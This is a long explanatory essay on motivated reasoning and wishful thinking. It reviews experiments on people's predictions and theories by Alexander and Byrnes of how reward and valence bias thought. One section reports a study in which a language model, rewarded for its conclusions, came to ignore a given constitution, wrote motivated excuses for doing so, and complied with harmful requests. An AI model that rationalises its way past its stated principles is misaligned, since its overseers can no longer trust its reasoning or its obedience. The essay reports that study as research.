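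In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) concluded from five experiments that "biased guessing" explains why a wish would change people's predictions but not their probability estimates. If half of the cards in a pack are pictures, the evidence favours neither answer when someone has to predict whether the next card will be a picture. She may as well name the outcome she wants, while still thinking that the chance is exactly one half. This fits the tendency for the effect of desire on predictions to be largest when the chance is 50%, although that trend was not statistically significant in the combined data.

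If biased guessing is the right explanation, most of the card experiments don't show desire changing belief. Biased guesses could still do harm. A manager who asks whether a report will be ready by Friday may get a yes from someone who thinks the chances are about even, and then plan as if the report were certain to be ready.

Games of chance may also restrain wishful thinking more than other situations do. The experimenters tell people the proportions, so people have little room to argue for a higher number. People also know that they are about to see the card. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that this makes them more careful, because they might turn out to be wrong and because high hopes would make losing more disappointing. Both restraints are weaker when people judge their own abilities or a result that is years away.

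Massey (2011) described the idea that preferences directly influence beliefs as still somewhat controversial after decades of research. He also suggested that experience might help people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones without making them less optimistic overall. People who know more about a subject have better evidence, but also more ways to justify the prediction they prefer.

### Electric shocks and lost money

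Economists have had mixed results too. Mayraz found wishful thinking in an experiment on price forecasts, but when Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate it in 2022, their participants seemed pessimistic. In 2019, Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. These experiments all offered people money they might gain. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues thought people might deceive themselves more when they had something to fear. They tested this in five experiments with 1,714 participants, reported in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024).

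The first experiment took place in a laboratory in Amsterdam with 60 participants. On each trial, a striped patch appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts came with a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Her answer had no effect on the shock, and she could win money for accuracy, so she had no practical reason to misreport what she thought she had seen, but it would be a relief to think she had seen the safe tilt.

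The researchers measured wishful thinking by comparing accuracy on safe and dangerous patterns. Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. Each tilt was dangerous on some trials and safe on others, so a habit of answering "left" could not explain the difference. The team replicated the effect with 50 people.

Three further experiments, run online, replaced the shock with a loss of money. People were less accurate about dangerous patterns than safe ones by about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. Averaged over all four experiments, they were right 78.1% of the time about safe patterns and 69.8% of the time about dangerous ones. Random guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced people's advantage over guessing by almost a third.

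This could again be biased guessing, since someone who isn't sure what she saw might just give the more comforting answer. The first experiment offers some evidence against this. Participants also stated how confident they were, under a payment scheme that made it best to be honest, and the threat moved their stated beliefs about as much as it moved their answers. This seems to be the best evidence from these studies that a wish can change the probability people assign to something, and not only which of two answers they choose. However, it comes from the smallest of the five experiments. The online experiments, including the one with the 17-point gap, recorded only which of two answers people gave, and the card studies had already shown that this kind of response is easy to bias.

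Engelmann and colleagues had expected people to trade comfort against the cost of being wrong. In their model, the gap between a person's belief in the correct answer when the pattern is safe and when it is dangerous is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much anxiety matters to her, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the shock would be, and M is the prize for accuracy. λ is how hard it is for her to deceive herself, which rises as the pattern becomes clearer. So people can be expected to deceive themselves more when the threat is worse, and less when the prize is larger or the pattern is clearer.

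Of these predictions, only the one about clearer evidence held up consistently. In the first experiment, the gap was about 2 points for the easiest patterns and 8 for the hardest. Raising the prize had no significant effect on the gap, whether from €1 to €20 in the first experiment, from 10 pence to £8 in the second, or from 5 pence to £10 in the third. People took longer to answer when the prizes were larger and said they were concentrating harder, so they had noticed the difference. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made them more anxious but didn't significantly increase the gap.

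In the fourth experiment, paying for accuracy seems to have helped only when it led people to get better evidence. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could count them. A larger prize reduced wishful thinking among the 154 people who said they sometimes counted. The 36 who said they always counted were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never did, and showed no significant wishful thinking. If the finding holds more widely, offering the analyst a bonus for an accurate forecast may do little unless it gets her to open her old records.

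These results partly answer the question Kunda left open. She had suspected that higher stakes might make the bias worse, but they neither worsened it nor directly reduced it. Engelmann and colleagues now suggest that people may be able to deceive themselves freely up to a certain point and not at all beyond it, with the clarity of the evidence setting the limit. This is close to Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. Money also did little in a 2012 study by Simmons and Massey, who offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions and found that they were still too optimistic about their team.

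The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence each time a certain pattern appeared. The others started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time a certain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to end up with £8. The first group's gap was about 14 points in the optimistic direction, and the second group's was about 5 points in the pessimistic direction.

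People in the second group may have been hedging. Someone who answers that she didn't see the winning pattern collects the accuracy bonus exactly when she misses out on the gain. The pessimism was small and not significant among people who said they liked risk, which supports this explanation. Hedging can't explain the first group's optimism, because a hedger who faced losses would report seeing the losing pattern.

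These experiments deserve to be taken seriously because the researchers assigned the wish at random, knew the correct answers, paid for accuracy, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Wishful thinking also seems to be a stable trait, since people in the online experiments who showed more of it in one half of the trials tended to show more in the other half (the correlation was about 0.5). Some people consistently showed the opposite bias. But the experiments come from a single team, and they tested what people believed they had just seen. The bias could be larger in forecasts of how a plan will go over several months, which leave more room for interpretation, but experiments with striped patches can't show how large it is there.

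### Do people learn more from good news than from bad?

Wanting an outcome might also affect how much people change their minds. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) reported that people give less weight to bad news about their future than to good news. In experiments of this kind, people estimate their own chance of suffering some misfortune, such as a serious disease. They then learn the average risk and give a second estimate. The researchers count an average below the first estimate as good news and one above it as bad news. People tended to change their estimates more after good news.

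Critics including Shah, Harris and Hahn have argued that this pattern could be a statistical artefact that would appear even if everyone reasoned perfectly. For example, suppose a woman thinks that 20% of people get a certain disease. Nobody in her family has had it, and she takes this to halve her own odds, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 8, which is a chance of about 11%.

Now suppose she learns that the average is really 17%. The researchers count this as bad news because it is higher than her estimate of 11%. But it is lower than the 20% she had assumed, so if she halves the new odds in the same way, her estimate should fall to about 9%. If she had instead learned that the average was 5%, her estimate should have fallen to about 3%. Both averages are six percentage points from her first estimate, but she moves strongly towards the "good" one and slightly away from the "bad" one. The study would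 therefore record her as ignoring bad news, although she has made no mistake.

Someone who thought her risk was above average would produce the opposite pattern. The two patterns would cancel out if both kinds of people were equally common, but people tend to think that misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to others. Researchers can deal with this problem by asking people to estimate the average before revealing it, and sorting the news by that estimate.

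Garrett and Sharot published a rebuttal in 2017, and Burton and colleagues repeated the artefact criticism in 2022. Hutmacher and colleagues don't take a side. Another objection, from Engelmann and colleagues, is that the original studies didn't experimentally vary what people wanted. Studies that avoid life events haven't resolved the matter. Möbius and colleagues found lopsided updating when the news reflected on people themselves, but follow-up experiments have had mixed results. Barron gave people news about their chances of winning money and found no difference in how they updated their beliefs after good and bad news.

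People may instead update evenly, but on evidence they have already chosen or interpreted in a biased way. Sommer and colleagues argued in 2024 that wishes may be unable to affect the updating itself. If they are right, a person could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still believe what she wants to, because of what she decided to read and how closely she checked it. Correcting how people collect evidence would then be more useful than correcting how they draw conclusions from it.

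### How firm the findings are

The best-established finding is that people judge evidence more leniently when they like the conclusion it supports. Hutmacher and colleagues report that researchers have replicated this many times, with different topics, materials and measures. Studies that tried to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs suggest that both matter, but don't reliably show how much each contributes. Another well-established finding is that people tend to predict that chance events will turn out the way they want, though much of this may be guessing.

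I would put the work on shocks and losses next. It is strong evidence that fear can bias what people report about ambiguous images, and somewhat weaker evidence that fear changes the probabilities they assign. Independent replications of the experiment with confidence ratings would help a lot. The evidence that people overestimate their chances of gaining something is weak, and several experiments are evidence against it. When people can see the odds of a random draw and must state a number, the average effect of wanting an outcome is about zero. Whether people learn more from good news than from bad is still contested.

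The evidence for biased memory is weaker than its frequent use in theories would suggest. A 1999 meta-analysis by Eagly and colleagues found that people remember information they agree with better than information they don't, but the effect was small and varied a lot between studies. The effect is also hard to interpret, because someone who likes a politician might forget his misdeeds, or might remember them well because she has had to think of excuses for them. If both count as motivated reasoning, we can't infer from how much she remembers whether she was motivated. This matters for the analyst because the simplest explanation of her 0.6 was that her early reports came to mind more easily than her late ones. Experiments like the one on introverted memories suggest that this can happen, but it may not be the main way that wishes distort beliefs.

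Researchers also disagree about which wishes are strong enough to bias reasoning. Some think a wish has this effect only if it involves a person's identity or self-image. On this view, a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee because she thinks of herself as a coffee drinker, and not just because she enjoys it. However, Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments that found similar biases in simple tasks where people learn from rewards and nothing about the self is at stake. It is still unclear whether the same brain processes cause both kinds of bias.

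## How reward shapes which thoughts continue

Reward teaches animals which actions to repeat. If it taught them what to believe in the same way, they should believe whatever feels best, but they mostly don't. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tries to explain why, developing an idea from a dialogue between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo.

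### Why people don't learn to overlook lions

A man who visits lion country and is mauled by a lion should be less inclined to make similar plans afterwards. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a brain repeats plans that turned out better than it expected and drops those that turned out worse. The same learning works on much smaller things. Someone with an injured foot soon starts to limp, perhaps without noticing, because normal steps hurt.

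Suppose the man spots a lion in time to run away. Recognising it frightens him, and this too is worse than he expected. If his visual system learned from pleasure and pain, it would learn to stop recognising lions, and the next one would eat him.

Alexander infers that the brain contains two kinds of process. Behavioural processes choose what to do, and learning from pleasure and pain improves them. Epistemic processes work out what is true. Learning from pleasure and pain would make these worse, so the brain must train them in some other way.

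Some activities seem to belong to both kinds. If the man sees a yellowish blob out of the corner of his eye, he has to turn his head to find out whether it is a lion. Turning his head is an action, but its only purpose is to learn something, and he may well dislike what he learns. Alexander thinks most people would look. But people who suspect they are behind on their taxes often dread opening their budgeting program, and their finances get worse while they avoid it.

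Roko Mijic described this kind of avoidance in 2010 as an "ugh field", an idea he credited to Anna Salamon and Jennifer Rodriguez-Müller. Learning from reward could produce one gradually. At first only the fine is unpleasant, then the letter that announces it, then any official envelope, and eventually the thought of paperwork. By that stage the person stops thinking about the letter before she has considered what to do about it.

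Alexander guesses that taxes are so new to human brains that several systems share the work, and that reward can train only some of them. If it could train them all, people could convince themselves that their taxes were done, and no letter would change their minds. But if even 5% of the process responded to reward, that could be enough to teach someone not to check. He explains political bias similarly. Finding out whether a favourite policy worked involves many small choices about which sources to read and how closely, and these choices resemble turning one's head. He thinks reward might also affect how far people change their minds about the policy.

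He presents this as speculation. He doesn't identify the brain systems involved, and he suggests that new tasks may end up on one kind of system or the other more or less at random, so we can't use his account to predict which tasks reward will distort.

### What the lion example gets wrong

Alexander published the best replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. In the main correction, a commenter called Fox said that the lion example misdescribes reinforcement learning. A system that learns from reward compares the actions available in its present situation. Once a lion is nearby, running away turns out better than standing still, and it doesn't matter that both are worse than having no lion nearby.

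The same applies to looking at the blob. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is a lion, that a mauling reduces the man's reward by 1,000, and that seeing the lion and escaping reduces it by 20. On average, ignoring the blob reduces his reward by 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, while looking reduces it by 0.05 × 20 = 1. Someone who learned from his total reward would learn to look, and reward could in principle train his visual system to recognise lions. Fox added that when an agent can't see the whole situation, this kind of learning works only if the agent's beliefs are roughly those that Bayes' rule would give. So reward favours accurate beliefs when it is used properly.

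Fox argued that people who leave tax letters unopened are learning properly, but from a faulty reward signal, because opening the letter hurts more than it should. Fox compared this to organisations that punish whoever brings bad news because they can't always tell the messenger from the person who caused the problem. Another commenter, KJZ, put more weight on delay. Lions punish a mistake within seconds, but a tax authority may take years. Suppose opening a letter causes someone 20 units of harm today and ignoring it will cause 100 next year. If she gives next year's harm only a tenth of its proper weight, it feels like 10 units, so she leaves the letter closed.

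Alexander agreed that an ideal reasoner would behave as Fox described, but he doubted that later consequences are what keep perception accurate. His example was an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. The investor feels clever when he sees a green arrow pointing up and stupid when he sees a red arrow pointing down. Because he never sells, seeing every arrow as green would do him no harm, yet he still sees the red ones as red. Alexander allowed that reward might train only the general principles of vision, in which case nobody could learn to misread the arrow without damaging the rest of their sight.

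I think Fox is right about the lion, as is Alexander about the arrow. Reward doesn't have to teach people to overlook dangers, but something other than the eventual harm from mistakes must protect clear perceptions from distortion. That protection may be weaker when an image is hard to read. This would fit the shock experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, where people misread briefly shown patterns in the comforting direction, although some of them may have been guessing.

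Another commenter suggested that the brain uses more than one reward signal. On this view, a region that helps people recognise objects is rewarded when something scary or exciting happens, so noticing a lion is rewarded there. The decision to open an email depends on higher-level planning, which learns from a signal of whether life is going well. This would explain why people look at a blob that might be a lion but don't open the email. The commenter was unsure of the details, and other readers disputed them.

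Gabriel, a commenter who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, focused on which thoughts get attention. He proposed this rough formula:

salience = probability of being right × value achieved if right

The analyst's thought that she can finish her report alone has a 0.3 chance of being right and is worth 100, so it scores 30. Her thought that she will be late has a 0.7 chance of being right, but if preparing for lateness would save her only 20, it scores 14. She therefore spends more time on the less likely possibility. This is a sensible way to decide what to think about, but it becomes a bias if she then treats the time she has spent on an idea as a sign that the idea is true. Gabriel expected this problem mostly in abstract questions, where people rarely find out what the probabilities were.

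### How valence selects the evidence

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, gives the fullest account of the mechanism. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, starts from the fact that people don't spend all day opening their wallets in the hope of finding them full of cash. He thinks this is because the brain's world model learns from prediction errors. It predicts the next sensory input and changes when the prediction is wrong. Someone who opens an empty wallet therefore comes to believe it is empty, whatever she wanted.

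A different signal, which Byrnes calls valence, controls what she does. It tracks how good or bad the current thought seems. If a thought has positive valence, her brain keeps it, and if the thought is a plan, she tends to carry it out. If the valence is negative, her brain discards the thought and looks for another. Valence therefore influences where she looks, what she reads, whom she talks to and what she thinks about next.

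Those choices determine what the world model learns from. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't just decide to believe it, but he can search the internet for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories, and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. His world model learns from the stories in the normal way, and he ends up with a sincere belief.

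This last step also depends on the reader losing track of how he selected his evidence. Fifty stories about violent socialists are very weak evidence about socialists in general if he searched for exactly those stories, and a careful reasoner would allow for that. Byrnes explains the lapse by proposing that valence also steers attention away from the fact that the reader selected the stories. This fits Kunda's claim that people don't notice how their wishes direct the search.

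People can also learn to avoid evidence before they know what it shows. Suppose someone would hate to doubt a belief, perhaps because his friends would think less of him. He has learned that taking a good argument seriously sometimes leads to doubt, so the idea of reading one becomes unpleasant, and he does something else. He may sincerely wish he were the kind of person who reads such arguments, but he will read one only if that wish outweighs the unpleasantness.

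### Coconuts and red teams

The same mechanism affects thinking that involves no new evidence. Byrnes's example is someone who wants to eat a coconut but doesn't know how to open it. She holds the ending in mind, "and then the coconut will be open", and searches for a beginning that would plausibly lead there. The search may take a while and most of her ideas will fail, but she keeps going because every thought along the way includes the ending, which she likes.

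Byrnes assumes that the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. For instance, the analyst might think of finishing the report by Friday, worth +5, while she considers skipping a meeting she enjoys, worth −2. The total is +3, so she continues. If she then asks how the report could end up late, she has to think of a late report, worth −5. Adding a neutral idea, such as the sales figures arriving on Wednesday, leaves the total at −5. She will probably drop the question, or stop at the first excuse.

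This is why companies use red teams, groups whose job is to find the flaws in a plan. Someone who designed a product doesn't want to discover that it will fail, because she would be embarrassed and have to fix it. Red team members want to find ways it could fail, so the search is rewarding for them.

Stopping a search early can do a lot of damage even if every step of it is sound. Suppose eight different problems could each make the analyst's report late, each has a 14% chance of happening, and they are independent. Her chance of avoiding them all is

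0.86⁸ ≈ 0.30

If she thinks of only three of the problems before giving up, she will calculate

0.86³ ≈ 0.64

She has judged each problem and multiplied correctly, but she has more than doubled her estimate. So a wish can change P(s | a), her prediction of how working alone would go, without changing any rule she uses to make predictions. She could correct the mistake only if she were willing to look up how often her reports have been late, because that record includes delays from problems she hadn't thought of.

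Byrnes warns that people don't always want what they appear to want. A small child told to pick up a bowl may make a show of being unable to lift it, because she wants to prove the request was unreasonable. Adults do similar things but hide them better. So the account also covers the analyst who secretly wants an extension.

This account also predicts less bias where mistakes have quick and painful consequences. Byrnes observes that most people don't fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. After getting wet enough times, they check the bag out of habit. A mistaken political opinion rarely harms the person who holds it in any direct way. This is close to KJZ's point about delay, but here the feedback teaches people habits of checking as well as particular facts. Byrnes's advice for building such habits on purpose relies on the same signal,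 since people have to make looking for their own errors feel good.

### When unpleasant thoughts persist

Anxious people seem to do the opposite of what this account predicts. Byrnes describes a parent who stares out of the window after their child misses a curfew, imagining that the child is injured, then arrested, then murdered. The parent surely doesn't want any of these things to happen, but keeps imagining more of them.

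Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample to the coconut model and explains it by involuntary attention. Someone with a badly itching arm can hardly think about anything else, even though the thoughts are unpleasant. Her brain discards one thought because of its negative valence, but the itch still holds her attention, so the next thought is also about the itch. In his view, anxiety similarly restricts the parent to thoughts about the missing child, so when the brain discards one dreadful possibility, another replaces it.

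The exception is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can now explain both why people ignore a danger (valence drove the thought away) and why they dwell on it (involuntary attention held it in place). To make a prediction, we would need to know beforehand how much anxiety it takes to switch from one to the other. For example, people in the shock experiments leaned on average toward the safe pattern, though one might have expected the threat of a shock to fix their minds on the dangerous one.

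### A short-range planner and a long-range one

Byrnes's account has a single signal of how good a thought seems, while the post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* proposes two planners that evaluate thoughts against different goals. The short-range planner is emotional. The long-range planner considers next week, other people's reactions, and everything the person has heard is good or bad for her. Motivated reasoning happens when the short-range planner finds thoughts that make its preferred option acceptable to the long-range planner.

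The post's main example is someone who has spent all evening playing the strategy game *Civilization*. At 10 pm the long-range planner proposes going to bed. This would end the fun, so the short-range planner tries out other thoughts. Most don't help, but eventually it comes up with "this turn isn't a very natural stopping point" or "half an hour won't matter much". If the long-range planner accepts one of these, the game continues. The short-range planner can do this without understanding deception, because it is still producing whatever leads to good feelings soon, and one of the things it can now influence is another planner.

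This model explains why the player makes excuses. If she simply valued the game more than sleep, she could keep playing without telling herself anything. The excuses make sense if some part of her has to be satisfied first. The model also explains why people defend themselves when an apology would serve them better, since apologising is unpleasant now and its benefits come later. The post uses both examples against the theory that people fool themselves mainly to persuade others, because nobody else is involved in the game and the defensive person usually makes things worse.

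Byrnes's account also explains the game. The thought of being tired tomorrow is unpleasant, and the thought that half an hour won't matter removes the unpleasantness, so the brain keeps the second thought. He commented on the post that a system built to search for good-seeming thoughts will naturally discover the strategy of "just don't think about the unpleasant possibility". On his account, the excuse only has to make the player's current thoughts feel better, so she doesn't have to persuade another part of her mind.

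A commenter raised a harder case for the two-planner model. Some gamblers think their next lottery ticket is a good investment, and competitors often overestimate their chances of winning, though neither group seems to get any short-term benefit from the mistake. The commenter noted that the model could still explain these cases if the belief itself counts as a benefit.

This helps explain the gambler. A ticket buys several days of pleasant hope but costs money, so the short-range planner has a reason to make the purchase look sensible to the long-range planner, which has to approve it. This explanation doesn't help much with a competitor who has already entered the race, because the long-range planner has nothing left to approve. If she overestimates her chances only because expecting to win is pleasant, then pleasant thoughts are lasting longer than unpleasant ones, as Byrnes's theory holds.

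Both accounts may be partly true. Another commenter, who had worked on the question in computational cognitive neuroscience, said that brain anatomy suggests a system for choosing movements later came to select thoughts too. Learning which thoughts lead to reward is much harder than learning which movements do, because clear feedback on thoughts is rare. Such a system could favour comforting thoughts in general, especially when an immediate pleasure is at risk.

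### Rewarding a language model for its conclusions

These essays argue mostly from everyday examples. Their claims would be hard to test directly on people, because an experimenter would have to reward someone's conclusions repeatedly while recording each step of the reasoning behind them. Researchers can do something similar with a language model, an AI system that produces text. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) had Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, write out its reasoning before each answer.

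They ran the experiment in five settings. Two used 288 questions that offered a choice between a safe option with a guaranteed, middling result and a risky option that might turn out better or worse. One copy of the model earned reward for recommending the safe option and another for the risky one. Two more settings used 299 questions about taking a smaller benefit now or a larger one later, again with one copy trained to favor each choice. The fifth setting used 300 harmful requests, and the model earned reward for complying with them.

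The researchers used about 80% of each set for training. For every training question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the researchers trained it to favour responses like the highest-scoring one over responses like the lowest-scoring one. They did this for ten rounds, which was usually enough for the model to earn the maximum reward. In the four settings with two options, the score depended only on the recommendation, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting. But each response also contained reasoning, so the training also strengthened whatever reasoning came before a rewarded recommendation.

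Howe and Carroll then tested the model on 58 to 62 new questions in each setting. This time the instructions included a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of what training had rewarded. For example, the copy trained to play safe now had to recommend the option with the highest potential reward, whatever the risk. Howe and Carroll measured how often each copy followed the constitution, and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (not genuine at all).

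In all five settings, obedience fell during training, and the average rating moved from mostly genuine to highly motivated. The copy trained to play safe followed the constitution almost 60% of the time after one round of training and well above 40% after two, and the rate kept falling.

One question offered a choice between a garden that might contain hidden treasures or nothing and a bamboo grove that was certain to contain several useful objects. The copy trained to play safe had a constitution that favoured maximising the payoff, but it picked the grove. It wrote that this principle supported its choice because the certainty of finding something was the highest potential reward. The copy trained to take risks picked the garden, although its constitution favoured minimising risk. It acknowledged that principle but wrote that finding nothing wasn't guaranteed and that the treasures were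 worth the risk.

The two copies started out the same and reward pushed them in opposite directions, so the reward must have caused the difference. The excuses were also new, because there was no constitution during training and the model couldn't have been rewarded for explaining one away.

However, the prompt encouraged excuses. In the four settings with two options, it asked the model what it wanted to do, and only then how the principles supported that choice. It also asked the model to explain how an apparent conflict with the principles actually fulfilled them. Howe and Carroll therefore ran a stricter version that left out the question about what the model wanted and told it to apply the principles rigorously. The models followed the principles more often, but in most settings they still did so less as training went on. The test with harmful requests also asked for an analysis of the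 principles before a plan, so asking the model what it wanted first can't explain the result there.

The ratings are less reliable than the counts of obedience. The rating model's instructions listed ignoring the constitution as a possible sign that reasoning wasn't genuine, so the ratings partly measure obedience too. The ratings were probably also too harsh. For the copy trained to play safe, the rating model judged only 45% of responses mostly genuine or better after the first round and 35% after the second, lower than the share that followed the constitution.

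Howe and Carroll show that rewarding conclusions can be enough to produce bad arguments for them in Llama, a language model with no childhood, no reputation to protect and no separately designed planner. This makes it more plausible that reward could do the same to people. But Llama learned from human writing, which contains many excuses, so it may have been imitating how people defend their choices. Its written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

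The experiment also didn't measure beliefs, so it shows the model misapplying a principle but not misjudging the chance of finding treasure. Reward acted on whole responses and changed the model between rounds of training, whereas valence, as Byrnes describes it, acts on each thought while a person is having it. The experiment has no equivalent of a person abandoning a thought because it hurts.

### How to tell the accounts apart

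Alexander's account predicts that the amount of bias depends on which brain system handles a task. Two tasks could be equally unpleasant, with equally slow feedback, and only one of them would be biased. In his account, reward also affects how far people change their minds. If he is right, some bias should remain even when everyone has the same evidence and attends to all of it, whereas Byrnes's mechanism would produce little bias in that case. Sommer and colleagues' suggestion that wishes can't affect updating itself favours Byrnes. The results with striped patches may favour Alexander, since nobody had time to look away, but people could still choose which part of a faint impression to dwell on before they answered.

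Fox thinks people leave letters unopened because they have an exaggerated dislike of opening them, and underestimate what the letters will cost because, separately, they are bad at estimating. On this view, if a friend made opening the letters pleasant, people should open more of them but guess no better about the ones still sealed. Byrnes would expect those guesses to improve too, because people could now bear to think about how much they might owe.

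Only Byrnes's account makes the ending a person has in mind decisive. An experimenter could ask people to list ways a plan might fail, and promise a randomly chosen half a payment if it fails. The people offered payment should list more problems and give the plan a lower chance of success. If everyone had to consider the same list of problems, most of the difference between the groups should disappear.

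The two-planner model predicts bias only when the bias could influence a decision. A nurse who has to work all night has no reason to persuade herself that losing sleep is harmless, because she can't go to bed anyway, so the model predicts that she will judge its effects as accurately as anyone. Byrnes would expect her to play them down, since they are unpleasant to think about. Some evidence supports him. Simmons and Massey's football fans were too optimistic about matches they couldn't affect, and the people in the shock experiments leaned toward the safe answer even though their answers had no influence on the shock. The two-planner model may be right about the late-night game, but it can't explain these cases unless a comforting belief counts as a reward in its own right.

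## How reasoning backward from a goal produces optimism

The analyst could raise her estimate to 0.6 even if no thought felt better to her than any other. She could start from the finished report, work out what would have led to it, and mistake the result for a forecast.

People have good reason to plan backward from a goal, since it is often faster than experimenting with whatever is easy to move. An essay on training one's reasoning with puzzles, *optimistic assumptions longterm planning and cope*, describes levels of the game *Baba Is You* in which some pieces are easy to push around but irrelevant to winning. Suppose a puzzle takes six moves, with ten options for each. A forward search then has a million sequences to consider. If only two moves could lead into each position on the way to the winning one, a backward search has 64.

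### What a backward search leaves out

The essay *Backchaining causes wishful thinking* attributes a lot of human optimism to backchaining, or reasoning backward from a goal. The planner finds something that would bring about the goal, then something that would bring that about, until she reaches a step she can take now. The essay suggests that the brain's dopamine system learns in a similar way, starting with what usually comes just before a reward, then what usually comes before that.

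At each stage, the planner looks for a way to satisfy the next precondition without looking for things that would prevent it from being met. With simple physical actions, this does little harm. An animal that pushes a stick into a termite mound doesn't need to estimate its chances, because it can pull the stick out and look. If the stick comes out bare because it was the wrong sort, the animal can add "right sort of stick" to its preconditions next time.

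The essay's main claim is that believing is an action too, and that human minds probably build chains of inference with the machinery they already had for building plans. A planner may therefore accept a belief as soon as she finds one plausible thing to support it. But an action like putting a rock in the fire brings about its result, while believing that the sales figures will arrive on Wednesday doesn't make them arrive. People also rarely find out quickly that a belief was wrong.

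The errors add up over a long chain. Suppose a plan depends on five independent beliefs, each with a 0.6 chance of being true. Every one of them is more likely true than false, but the chance that all five are true is

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

A planner who checks each belief separately will find nothing wrong with the plan. She has found a way to succeed, but she still has to work out how likely it is to work.

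The essay offers no experiments, and its claim that planning and inference share an algorithm is a guess. It also says that a forward-chaining planner wouldn't have this bias, though such a planner would probably have too many possibilities to consider to get anything done. A simple test would be to have people plan forward and backward and compare their predictions.

### Planning backward made people less optimistic

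Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, ran four experiments of this kind and found the opposite of what the essay might lead one to expect. In the first, 232 undergraduates imagined that it was 2 pm and that they had a dinner date at 8 pm. They wrote down how they would get ready on a timeline divided into half hours. One group worked back from 8 pm, another worked forward from 2 pm, and a third received no instructions about direction. Everyone then predicted when they would be ready.

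In all four experiments, the backward planners predicted later finishing times than the other participants. The fourth also recorded actual finishing times, and their predictions were less biased. The researchers think that planning in an unfamiliar order may disrupt people's usual tendency to imagine everything going smoothly. Participants' answers to follow-up questions suggested that planning backward may have made them pay more attention to obstacles and interruptions.

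These results count against the idea that working in reverse order causes optimism. They count less against the essay's main argument, because the forward planners weren't forward-chaining in the essay's sense. They knew the story ended with them ready for the date, and they could choose steps that led there. A true forward-chaining planner would start at 2 pm and ask what was likely to happen next, including interruptions such as an hour-long phone call. Wiese and colleagues note that people usually plan for success rather than failure, and that asking them for a more detailed plan sometimes makes their predictions worse. The optimism more likely comes from planners taking success for granted while they fill in the steps.

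### How an assumption turns into evidence

Suppose that the analyst needs sales figures from another department, and that they have a 0.4 chance of arriving by Wednesday. If they do, she has a 0.6 chance of finishing by Friday. If they don't, her chance is 0.1. Overall, her chance is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

Now she plans backward. She imagines the report finished and asks whether the figures arrived on time. Bayes' rule gives

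0.4 × 0.6 / 0.30 = 0.8

This is the right answer to her question. If she does finish, the figures probably came. But suppose she then forgets why she thought so, and uses 0.8 as her forecast for the figures. Her chance of finishing now seems to be

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

By assuming success, she has made it look more likely, though she has learned nothing about the other department. If she repeats the reasoning, she will put the figures at 0.96 and her own chances at 0.58, high enough for her to turn down the extension. Further rounds bring her estimate of her own chances closer to 0.6.

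*Fake Causality* describes a similar mistake in scientific explanation. Chemists once believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. They inferred its properties from the heat and brightness of fire, and then felt that phlogiston explained why fire is hot and bright. Judea Pearl's methods for calculating with networks of beliefs prevent this by keeping evidence that runs from effects back to causes separate from predictions that run from causes to effects. According to the essay, people don't keep the two separate. The analyst's reasoning is weaker than the chemists' because she starts from something she only hopes for, rather than something she has observed.

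### Planning as inference

Some AI researchers deliberately design systems to plan this way. The method, called planning as inference, is to assume that the goal is reached and infer which actions would have led there. This lets them use the well-developed tools of probabilistic inference to choose actions. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) gives the standard account, including how the method produces optimism.

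Levine adds an imaginary event to the model, which we can call success. Its probability at each step rises exponentially with the reward r:

P(success | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here s is the current situation and a is the action. A positive reward would give a probability above 1, but subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward prevents this without changing how they compare. The planner assumes success at every step and works out which actions would then be most probable.

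This works well when each action has only one possible result, because the course of action with the highest total reward is then the most probable one. When chance is involved, assuming success also changes what the planner believes about the world:

P(s′ | s, a, success) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × P(success | s′)

The first factor on the right is the ordinary prediction of how likely the action is to lead to situation s′. The second is larger for situations from which success is more likely, so the planner judges a good result more probable because it is good.

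Suppose a safe act always gives a reward of 1. A risky act gives 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 0.5. The planner considers both acts equally likely beforehand.

| Act and result | Chance given the act | exp(reward) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, reward 1 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Risky, reward 5 | 0.1 | 148.41 | 14.84 |
| Risky, reward 0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

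If the planner assumes both success and the risky act, its probability for the good result rises from 0.10 to about 0.94 (14.84 / 15.74). The risky act gets about 85% of the total weight (15.74 / 18.46), although it is worth half as much on average as the alternative.

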